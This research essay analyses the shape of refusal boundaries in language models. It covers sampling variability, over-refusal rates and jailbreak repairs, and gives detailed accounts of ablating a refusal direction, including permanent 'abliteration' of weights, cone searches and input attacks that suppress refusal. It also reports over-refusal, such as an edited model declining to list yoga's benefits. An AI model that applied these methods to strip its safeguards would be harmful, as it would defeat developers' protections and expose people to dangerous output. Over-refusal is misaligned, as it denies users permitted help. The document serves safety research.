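# The Shape of Refusal Boundaries in Language Models, and Whether Fixing One Failure Prevents Others

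## What a refusal boundary is and where it can be measured

A public chatbot answers most requests but refuses some, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. The refusal boundary is the set of inputs, or of internal states, at which a language model changes from mostly refusing to mostly complying. People keep finding prompts that get harmful requests across this boundary, and developers keep repairing the models in response. It is hard to predict how much a given repair will cover, which depends partly on the shape of the boundary.

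### How training produces a boundary

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. They then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal comes mainly from this second stage.

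*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional refusal training, which treated each prompt as either safe or unsafe and taught the model to comply fully or refuse outright. The paper compares two prompts that ask for the same figures for a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise and refused when it stated its aim more bluntly, so the refusal boundary fell between two wordings of the same request.

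For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets zero, while a safe, general answer can still score well. A model trained this way responds to a wide range of requests with an overview that withholds the details. These answers are neither refusals nor full compliance, so anyone measuring the boundary has to decide how to classify them.

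### Refusal is a probability

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs it draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens; at temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the software always takes the top one. At ordinary settings the same prompt can therefore meet with a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. The compliance probability of a prompt *x*, written *p(x)*, is the chance that the model complies when its answer is sampled repeatedly, and the simplest estimate is to ask *N* times and count:

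*p(x)* ≈ (number of complying answers) / *N*

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or compliance). The models consistently refused most prompts. The Llama model that Larsen studied most closely was least consistent on requests for copyrighted text and almost always consistent on self-harm.

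Larger commercial models also respond inconsistently to the same prompt. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless prompts that six production models had refused once and asked each four more times. Between 1.9 and 15.0% of the prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers. These shares are rough, since they rise to between 22 and 35% under a looser rule for answers on which the graders disagreed. In models that reason at length before answering, the reasoning also varies randomly between runs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines prompts for which refusal depends almost entirely on which line of reasoning the model happens to produce.

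The refusal boundary is the set of points where *p(x)*, the probability of compliance, equals ½. Few actual prompts will have exactly this probability, so in practice the boundary lies between a prompt below ½ and a neighbour above it.

Placing the boundary at a compliance probability of one half is a convention, and a prompt on the refusing side of it can still get a complying answer if it is sent repeatedly. If *p* is the probability of compliance on each try, someone who asks *K* times gets at least one complying answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a prompt with *p* = 0.01 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them, though many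 of those requests were hardly harmful.

How steeply *p* changes near the boundary therefore matters as much as where the boundary lies, and temperature affects the steepness. Under perfectly greedy decoding, *p* could only be 0 or 1, so it would jump from one to the other at the boundary. Average rates hide the effect of temperature on individual prompts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 refused 91.0% of one set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding and 88.6% under sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues examined prompts individually and found that as the temperature rose, the average attack success rate stayed mostly flat, but the rate for many prompts rose from practically zero to slightly above it, which an attacker can exploit by trying those prompts repeatedly.

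### Prompts, activations and training settings

Researchers use the term "boundary" when studying three different spaces, and applying a finding about one space to another requires justification.

Each point in the space of prompts is a sequence of tokens. The space is discrete, so no prompt lies between two that differ in one token. It also has no obvious measure of distance. Two prompts can be called near because few of their tokens differ or because they mean the same thing, and these measures often disagree. Inserting "not" adds one token but reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. A refusal boundary can therefore look jagged under one measure and orderly under the other.

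Activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt. The ones that matter most here make up the residual stream, the vector that a transformer (the standard design of language model) keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write *x*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for the vector of token *i* at the start of layer *l*. It begins as a fixed code for the token, and each layer then makes two additions:

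*x̃*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = *x*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾(*x*₁⁽ˡ⁾, …, *x*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

*x*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = *x̃*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾(*x̃*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the current token and the ones before it, and the second step (MLP, a small network) works only on the current token. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Since every step adds its output to what is already there, the residual stream is a running total.

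Activation space is the continuous space of all values that a model's activation vector can take at a given layer. Two vectors at the same layer are near each other if the straight-line distance or the angle between them is small. A single prompt produces a vector for every layer and token, so researchers have to choose which ones to study. Arditi and colleagues studied those at the tokens that the chat format places after the user's instruction, just before the model begins to answer. By editing vectors directly, they also found a refusal direction, which induces refusal when added and suppresses it when removed. Such edits can reach states that no prompt produces, because there are only finitely many prompts of limited length but infinitely many points in a continuous space. Editing also requires access to the network's internals, so most of this evidence comes from open-weight models of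 up to about 70 billion parameters and may not hold for the strongest current systems.

Training hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network's weights change at each step. Each point in hyperparameter space represents an entire training run, and nearby points represent runs with almost the same settings. Researchers have found that the boundary in this space between runs that succeed and runs that fail is fractal. Because hyperparameters are not inputs to the finished model, a user's request cannot cross this boundary.

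### Two errors, and a trade between them

A refusal boundary can fail in two ways. The model may comply with a harmful request, or it may refuse a harmless one, often because it resembles a harmful one. The second failure is called over-refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that causes the first by getting the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In Jordan's tests, the six models refused at most 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older collection, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and trickier one.

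Measuring only one of the errors gives misleading results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a model safety index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, shows how the errors are linked. Suppose the model gives each request a degree of suspicion and refuses above some threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two bell curves overlap. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of harmless ones that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

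*d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*  and  *c* = −½[*z(H)* + *z(F)*]

*d′* is the distance between the two curves, which measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *c* is the position of the threshold, and when it is lower, the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The average *c* was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering. All 13 models shifted in the same direction, although the three strongest were tested on only about 30 requests each. The separation *d′* varied much less, between roughly 2.25 and 2.46. With *d′* = 2.4, the formulas imply that a model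 at the stricter threshold (*c* = 0.30) lets through 18% of harmful requests and refuses 6.7% of harmless ones. At the looser threshold (*c* = 0.55), it lets through 26% and refuses 4.0%.

Developers openly accept more of one error to reduce the other. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for the classifiers (separate models that screen traffic) around Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is skilled at hacking, and accepted that they would block some benign uses. Better separation of harmful from harmless requests can reduce both errors at once, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found large differences between models in *d′*, which measures that separation. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

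### What a repair might cover

A repair, or patch, is a change made in response to a known failure, by retraining the model, updating a filter or editing activations. The notation of Chouldechova and colleagues helps describe what a repair could protect against. It distinguishes the harmful request *P*, the transformation *τ* that disguises it, and the method that generates transformations. Examples of transformations include adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" and rewriting the request in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits.

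Suppose a developer has used a handful of requests to repair a model against one such appended order. The easiest test of the repair applies the same attack to a new request, keeping *τ* fixed and changing *P*. A harder test uses a new attack from the same family, such as a differently worded order to open with agreement. The hardest test uses an attack from a different family, such as the Base64 encoding. Attacks in a family work in the same way but differ in wording or target. Where one family ends is partly a matter of judgement, so a claim that a repair stops "unseen attacks" means little unless it is clear which of these tests the repair passed.

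A repair can also pass all of these tests merely by lowering the threshold *c*, which will stop some attacks from every family but also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Evidence that a repair generalizes therefore has to include its effect on over-refusal.

### How the scoring can distort the shape

Measuring a refusal boundary requires classifying each answer as a refusal or not. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, is not an error message or a block by the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. Such a rule will count an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as a success. Jordan measured both errors. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's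 refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when other models judged the answers, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then helps. For Opus 5, which declines conversationally, the rate was 7.0% with phrase matching and 11.5% when other models judged.

The alternative is to have a second language model, called a judge, read the answer and label it. Judges handle meaning better but disagree with one another. On two of the models that *MultiBreak* (2026) tested, two recent judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart. A judge's error can also depend on which model's answers it reads. If the true success rate is *α*, and a judge recognizes a share *TPR* of true successes and wrongly flags a share *FPR* of failures, the measured rate averages *TPR·α* + *FPR·*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, with a judge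 that is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A repair that changes only the style of a model's answers could therefore change the measured success rate, by changing the judge's error rates, without changing the model's safety.

Sampling each prompt only once can make a smooth boundary look ragged. If compliance probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 along a row of prompts, single samples produce a mixture of refusals and answers, and repeated sampling is needed to reveal the gradual decline. The judge's mistakes add isolated irregularities even where the model's output is constant. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer five times, character for character, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. The measured instability also depends on how partial answers are classified. Across Larsen's four models, 24.9% of prompts changed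 label at least once when partial answers had their own label, 17.8% when they counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusal.

In commercial systems, refusals don't come only from the model. About half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's screening came from a separate classifier that stopped the request before or during the answer. Mapping refusals from outside the system would therefore show the model's and the classifier's boundaries together, with a corner wherever they cross.

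Even without these artefacts, the boundary could have very different shapes. The harmful requests that get through might all lie in one broad, smooth bulge, so that correcting the model at a few points also fixes the region around them. Or the region of compliance might extend into the region of refusal in many thin, separate branches, each of which someone has to find and close. The shape may also differ between spaces. Two prompts with no words in common can produce nearly the same activations, so a repair made in activation space might fix both.

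## Removing one direction from thirteen chat models

Much of the case for a simple refusal boundary goes back to a 2024 experiment. Arditi and colleagues first looked for the circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads, that makes a chat model refuse. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post that previewed their paper. They then tried a coarser hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce the same feature partway through the network and that this feature makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

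### Estimating the direction

For each model they used 128 harmful instructions from three public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as drafting a speech. At each layer *l* and each token position *i* after the instruction, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over each set and subtracted:

*r*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = *μ*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − *ν*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here *μ* is the average on harmful prompts and *ν* is the average on harmless ones. The result is the difference in means, a vector whose direction is the one along which the two averages differ and whose length is the distance between them. Dividing the vector by its length gives a unit vector, *r̂*.

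This produces many candidates. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and its chat format places five tokens after the instruction, which makes 160. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues tried each one on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. Generating full answers every time would have been slow, so they looked only at the first token of the reply. Each model family opens its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If *P* is the total probability of those tokens, then

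refusal metric = log [*P* / (1 − *P*)]

is positive when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal.

The selected candidate was the one whose removal lowered this metric most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to make the average metric positive on harmless instructions. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because removing a direction near the output could disable refusal simply by blocking the word "I".

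In Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12, at the marker that closes the user's turn. With this direction removed, the average metric on harmful instructions was −9.7, or odds of about 17,000 to 1 against the response opening with a refusal. With it added, the average on harmless instructions was 7.7, or about 2,200 to 1 in favour. Adding the selected direction for Llama-3 70B had a much weaker effect, with the metric reaching only 0.13, barely better than even odds.

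The difference in means only proposes candidates. The search then keeps the one that best controls refusal when added or removed, so the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect. Arditi and colleagues leave open what it represents, and suggest that it could be something like harm or danger. In four models they checked, the direction also responded to harmful prompts in the base model, which has had no refusal training. Refusal training therefore seems to use a representation that already exists.

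### Ablation and addition

Directional ablation removes the part of a vector *x* that lies along *r̂*:

*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*x*)

The product *r̂*ᵀ*x* is a single number that measures how far *x* extends along *r̂*. Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every token and every layer, after both the attention step and the MLP step, so that no part of the network could write the direction back in. Activation addition is a lighter edit:

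*x*′ = *x* + *r*

They applied it at every token, but only at the layer from which *r* came.

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, the harmful average is (4, 1), and the harmless average is (0, 1). Then *r* = (4, 0) and *r̂* = (1, 0). For a harmful prompt at (3, 4), the product *r̂*ᵀ*x* is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3, so ablation subtracts 3×(1, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The second coordinate, which stands for everything else the model represents, stays the same. A prompt at (−3, 4) would also end up at (0, 4), because ablation sets the first coordinate to zero regardless of its value. Adding *r* to a harmless prompt at (0, 2) gives (4, 2), whose first coordinate matches the harmful average.

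Subtracting *r* also stops a model from refusing, but it damages the model's ordinary answers more than ablation does. In Llama-3 8B, ablation raised the model's prediction error on its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. In the two-dimensional example, subtraction would move the harmless average to (−4, 1), far from any ordinary prompt, whereas ablation would leave it at (0, 1).

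Ablation can also be made permanent, with exactly the same effect, by replacing every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with *W* − *r̂r̂*ᵀ*W*. Doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5. The method spread quickly, including in an adapted form called "abliteration". In a later comment on the forum post, the paper's supervisor counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names.

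### What happened to refusal

The thirteen models were four Qwen, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama-2 and two Llama-3 models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested each on 100 new harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, using greedy decoding. They computed a refusal score, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase, and a safety score, the share that the judge model Llama Guard 2 labelled safe.

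Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of the instructions. Ablation sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. For Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores can differ because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B offered to help but then explained that the Earth is round.

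The unedited models seldom refused when given 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, but adding *r*, instead of removing it, made them start refusing. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

A second test, on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, gave a less uniform result. With ablation, the three larger Qwen models produced harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of the requests. The Llama-2 models did so only when their default system prompt, which tells them to avoid harmful content, was absent:

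| Model with the direction removed | Attack success without system prompt | Attack success with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |

Giving the same system prompt to Qwen 14B lowered its rate only from 84.3% to 78.0%, so the prompt's wording doesn't explain the difference. System prompts seem to affect Llama-2 models more strongly in general.

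### What else the edit changed

Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on standard tests to check whether ablation had simply broken them. If it had, the loss of refusal would be little evidence of how refusal works. The tests included MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

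| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest of the other drops was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on GSM8K. TruthfulQA fell in all thirteen models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a chat model's caution affects its answer. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for a cover-up. So the direction also affects some answers that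 involve no refusal.

### What has held up since

The direction also controls refusal in languages other than English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating a direction estimated from English prompts made every model they tested more compliant in every language. They then ablated directions estimated from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, each in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compliance with harmful requests approached or exceeded 90% in every language in which the models had previously refused reliably. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

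Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any edit, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues also found that the directions from different languages are nearly parallel, but that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in other languages than in English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the four other languages they compared. They argue that this weaker separation is why translating a request can work as a jailbreak. It can't be the whole explanation, because German had a lower score than Yoruba (0.22 against 0.32), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful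 requests in German.

The estimated refusal direction also changes little when researchers vary the prompts and refusals used to compute it. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnchorRep* while building a defence that needed a refusal direction. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they estimated the direction by comparing Llama-3-8B's activations on 15 harmful prompts alone with its activations on the same prompts followed by a refusal, worded in ten different ways. They then repeated the estimate with fewer or more prompts, fewer or more refusal wordings, and a rephrased set of wordings. Each change on its own gave a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 to the original. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.94 is an angle of about 20 degrees.) The two least similar versions, which differed in both the number and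 the phrasing of the refusals, had a similarity of 0.85, or about 32 degrees.

This is good evidence that the estimate does not depend on the particular sample used, but it covers only one model and one kind of contrast. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* and found that the directions were much further apart, although adding any of them had nearly the same effect.

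Results on newer models are mixed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in three small models that controls whether the answer opens with a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* studied four open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters that reason before they answer. Ablation increased harmful compliance less reliably in these models than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. Since the strongest current systems also reason at length, the clear 2024 result may not hold for them.

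### Why a switch does not reveal a surface

Arditi and colleagues do not claim that the refusal boundary is a flat plane in activation space, and their experiment could not establish that it is. If the boundary were flat, the model would refuse whenever the component of its activation along the refusal direction exceeded some threshold, and a jailbreak would have to bring that component below the threshold.

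Suppose the model with two-dimensional activations follows one of two rules. Under the flat rule, it refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. Under the wavy rule, it refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2 + sin(*x*₂), where *x*₂ is the second coordinate, so the threshold varies between 1 and 3. Under both rules, the model complies when ablation sets the first coordinate to 0, and refuses when adding *r* to a harmless prompt raises that coordinate from near 0 to about 4. The experiment would therefore give the same result whether the boundary was flat, gently wavy or very ragged, as long as the threshold stayed between 1 and 3.

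The rules disagree only about states in that middle zone. For example, the model refuses a harmful prompt at (2.5, 0) under either rule, because the threshold there is 2. If a change of wording moves the prompt to (2.5, 1.57), the model still refuses under the flat rule, but under the wavy rule the threshold rises to 3 and the model complies. A jailbreak of this kind would not need to change the prompt's component along the refusal direction, which stays at 2.5.

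Few of the prompts in the experiment were borderline. Requests for a computer virus, for example, are far from requests to parse a sentence. Arditi and colleagues also filtered their validation and test data, discarding harmful instructions that the model would probably have answered and harmless ones that it would probably have refused. This was sensible for finding a direction, but it removed many of the prompts that could have shown the shape of the boundary. A plot in their forum post has the same limit. A single axis separates harmful from harmless prompts in the plot, but this doesn't show that the boundary is flat, because many curved surfaces could also separate two groups so far apart.

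A jailbreak can change only the words of the prompt, so it may not be able to do what ablation does. Some jailbreaks do seem to work by suppressing the direction. Arditi and colleagues found an adversarial suffix that did this in Qwen 1.8B, but that evidence covers only one suffix and one small model.

The Llama-2 results are direct evidence against the simplest version of the flat rule. If the component along one fixed direction decided whether the model refuses, erasing it should have produced compliance with or without a system prompt. But with the direction erased and the system prompt present, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests. Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction without a system prompt, so a somewhat different direction may matter with one. The boundary could then still be flat in each setting, but a single direction would not describe both.

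The language results give more support to a flat boundary. The directions are nearly parallel in many languages, as expected if the model applied a common rule to all of them. In Wang and colleagues' plots, harmful prompts that got past refusal also lay between the harmful and harmless groups, as they would if translation had moved them part of the way towards a shared threshold. But these plots show only two of thousands of dimensions and would hide a good deal of unevenness in the others.

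### What a flat boundary would predict for repairs

The flat rule is still worth taking seriously because it makes a clear prediction about repairs. If the model refuses whenever the component along one direction exceeds a threshold, then a repair's effect on a disguised harmful request depends only on how far below the threshold the request falls, whichever attack family it belongs to.

Suppose the threshold is 2, and three attacks from unrelated families reduce the component on the same harmful request to 1.6, 1.3 and −1. A developer who knows only about the first attack makes a repair that raises the component by 1 on every prompt. The three values become 2.6, 2.3 and 0, so the repair stops the first attack and also the second, which the developer didn't know about, but the third still works. The model also now refuses a harmless prompt whose component rose from 1.2 to 2.2. The repair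 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 1. A better repair would raise the component only on harmful requests, and under the flat rule it would stop every attack that leaves the component short of the threshold by less than the repair adds.

Under the wavy rule, the attacks at 1.6 and 1.3 might get through at different dips in the boundary. Retraining could fill in one dip and leave the other open, however similar the two shortfalls were. Repairing a model against one family of attacks and testing it on others can therefore distinguish the two rules. If the boundary is flat, the attacks that still work should be those that pushed the component lowest before the repair, whereas if it is wavy, an attack's survival should depend more on how closely it resembles the one used in the repair.

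Even a perfectly flat boundary would not guarantee that retraining generalizes. The boundary would lie in activation space, and the network's earlier layers determine where each prompt falls relative to it. Training on a few disguised requests might change only where those layers place requests with the same disguises, leaving every other attack where it was.

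## Searching for more than one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues chose each refusal direction from a short list of candidates, all of them differences between average activations. A model could have other directions that control refusal but are not on such a list. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them in seven chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. In every model, they found a continuous range of directions that control refusal, and they concluded that refusal does not depend on a single one.

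### Training a direction instead of measuring it

They required a refusal direction to have two properties. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful prompts without changing how it handles harmless ones.

They then turned these requirements into a loss, a number that falls as a candidate vector *r* gets better at meeting them:

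*L* = 1.0 · *L*(ablation) + 0.2 · *L*(addition) + 1.0 · *L*(retain)

The ablation term measures how unlikely the model is to give a harmful answer to a harmful prompt when *r* is ablated. The addition term measures how unlikely the model is to refuse a harmless prompt when *r* is added at one layer. The retain term measures how much ablating *r* changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. The search starts from a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed.

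The first two terms need target answers and refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the answers by ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction on harmful prompts, and the refusals by adding it on harmless ones. They therefore trained every new direction to reproduce the effects of the difference-in-means direction. They list this as a limitation because it could hide mechanisms that lead to other kinds of answers.

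Ablating a single trained direction removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates were 80.3% and 79.7%, respectively. The trained direction also lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Arditi and colleagues had seen these scores fall in every model. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the earlier damage therefore came from the method of estimating the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

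A vector can have one of the two required properties without the other, switching refusal on well but switching it off poorly. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction for Llama 3 8B without the ablation term, ablating it produced harmful answers only 20% of the time, compared with over 80% when they used both terms.

### Cones of directions

To look for more than one direction, they trained a set of *N* vectors at right angles to one another, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and considered every combination of them with non-negative weights:

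*R*ₙ = { *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0 }

This set is a cone. In two dimensions, it is the quarter-turn wedge between two perpendicular arrows, and in three dimensions it is like the inside corner of a room. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal by itself, which is much stricter than requiring this only of the *N* basis vectors. The weights can't be negative because adding −*b*₂ would push the model towards compliance and work against *b*₁.

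At each step of the search, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled directions evenly from the cone, computed the loss on those samples and on the basis vectors, adjusted the basis, and made its vectors orthogonal again. They included the basis vectors in the loss because these lie on the edges of the cone, where performance tends to degrade first.

They tested each finished cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time. All seven models had cones of up to five dimensions, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had low attack success rates. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rates of the weakest directions fell sharply at five dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, performance declined faster in the smaller models, possibly because their residual-stream vectors contain fewer numbers (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with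 5,120 in the 14-billion one), which leaves less room for perpendicular directions that work. Inducing refusal was easier than removing it, and nearly all the directions sampled from the Qwen cones induced refusal when added.

Different directions in a cone also succeed on somewhat different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, picking the best of a few sampled directions for each prompt gave more harmful answers than ablating a single direction and picking the best of the same number of randomly sampled answers. The advantage disappeared with many samples, because random variation in the answers then mattered more.

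A cone does not in itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends only on the component along one direction *v*, and a harmful prompt has a component of size *a* along *v* and nothing elsewhere in the cone. Ablating a direction at angle *θ* to *v* leaves

*a*(1 − cos²*θ*)

Ablating either of two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to *v*, would remove half of the component along *v*. If that is enough to stop the model refusing, both count as refusal directions, even though only *v* matters. If *v* runs through the middle of an *N*-dimensional cone, ablating one basis vector removes 1/*N* of the component, which is half in two dimensions but only a fifth in five. Ablation would then work less well as the dimension increases and worst at the edges of the cone, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. Stronger evidence for more than one refusal direction has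 to come from directions that don't overlap with *v*.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore trained refusal directions at right angles to the difference in means. If *r* is perpendicular to *v*, then ablating *v* leaves the component along *r* exactly as it was:

*r*ᵀ(*x* − *v̂v̂*ᵀ*x*) = *r*ᵀ*x*

This holds only at the point of the edit, because later layers compute new values from the edited activation. If a later layer writes to *v* only when *r* is present, ablating *r* will also remove *v*, and the two directions are successive steps of one process.

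They checked for this by tracking how strongly each direction appeared in the activations on 128 harmful prompts, using the cosine similarity at every layer. Ablating the perpendicular direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and the reverse was also true. They concluded that geometry alone can't establish independence and proposed a stricter test. Two directions *λ* and *μ* have representational independence if, at every layer *l* in the range considered,

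cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾, *λ*) = cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾ with *μ* ablated, *λ*)

cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾, *μ*) = cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾ with *λ* ablated, *μ*)

In words, ablating either direction leaves the other exactly as prominent as before. They added a penalty to the loss for any departure from this over the first 90% of the layers. They then searched for such directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and of every direction already found. Results varied so much between runs that they trained five candidates each time and kept the best.

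When these directions were ablated individually, the attack success rate fell with each new one, though it stayed well above that of a random direction. Ablating them together was more effective. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction and exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction at four, with little gain after that. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

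This is the best evidence that refusal has several separate contributors, but the combined test covers only one model, with 2 billion parameters. The penalty also doesn't cover the last tenth of the network, where the effects of two directions might converge. The directions matter even when activations aren't edited directly. Wollschläger and colleagues constructed inputs that greatly reduced the model's activation along the first independent direction and got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated that direction.

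### Refusing for different reasons

Joad and colleagues instead looked for several directions by grouping refusals by reason. Their eleven categories included hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack essential information, and requests that assume the model has a body. For each category, they computed the difference in means between 32 refused prompts and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Chance differences between samples can't explain this, since repeated estimates within a category had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

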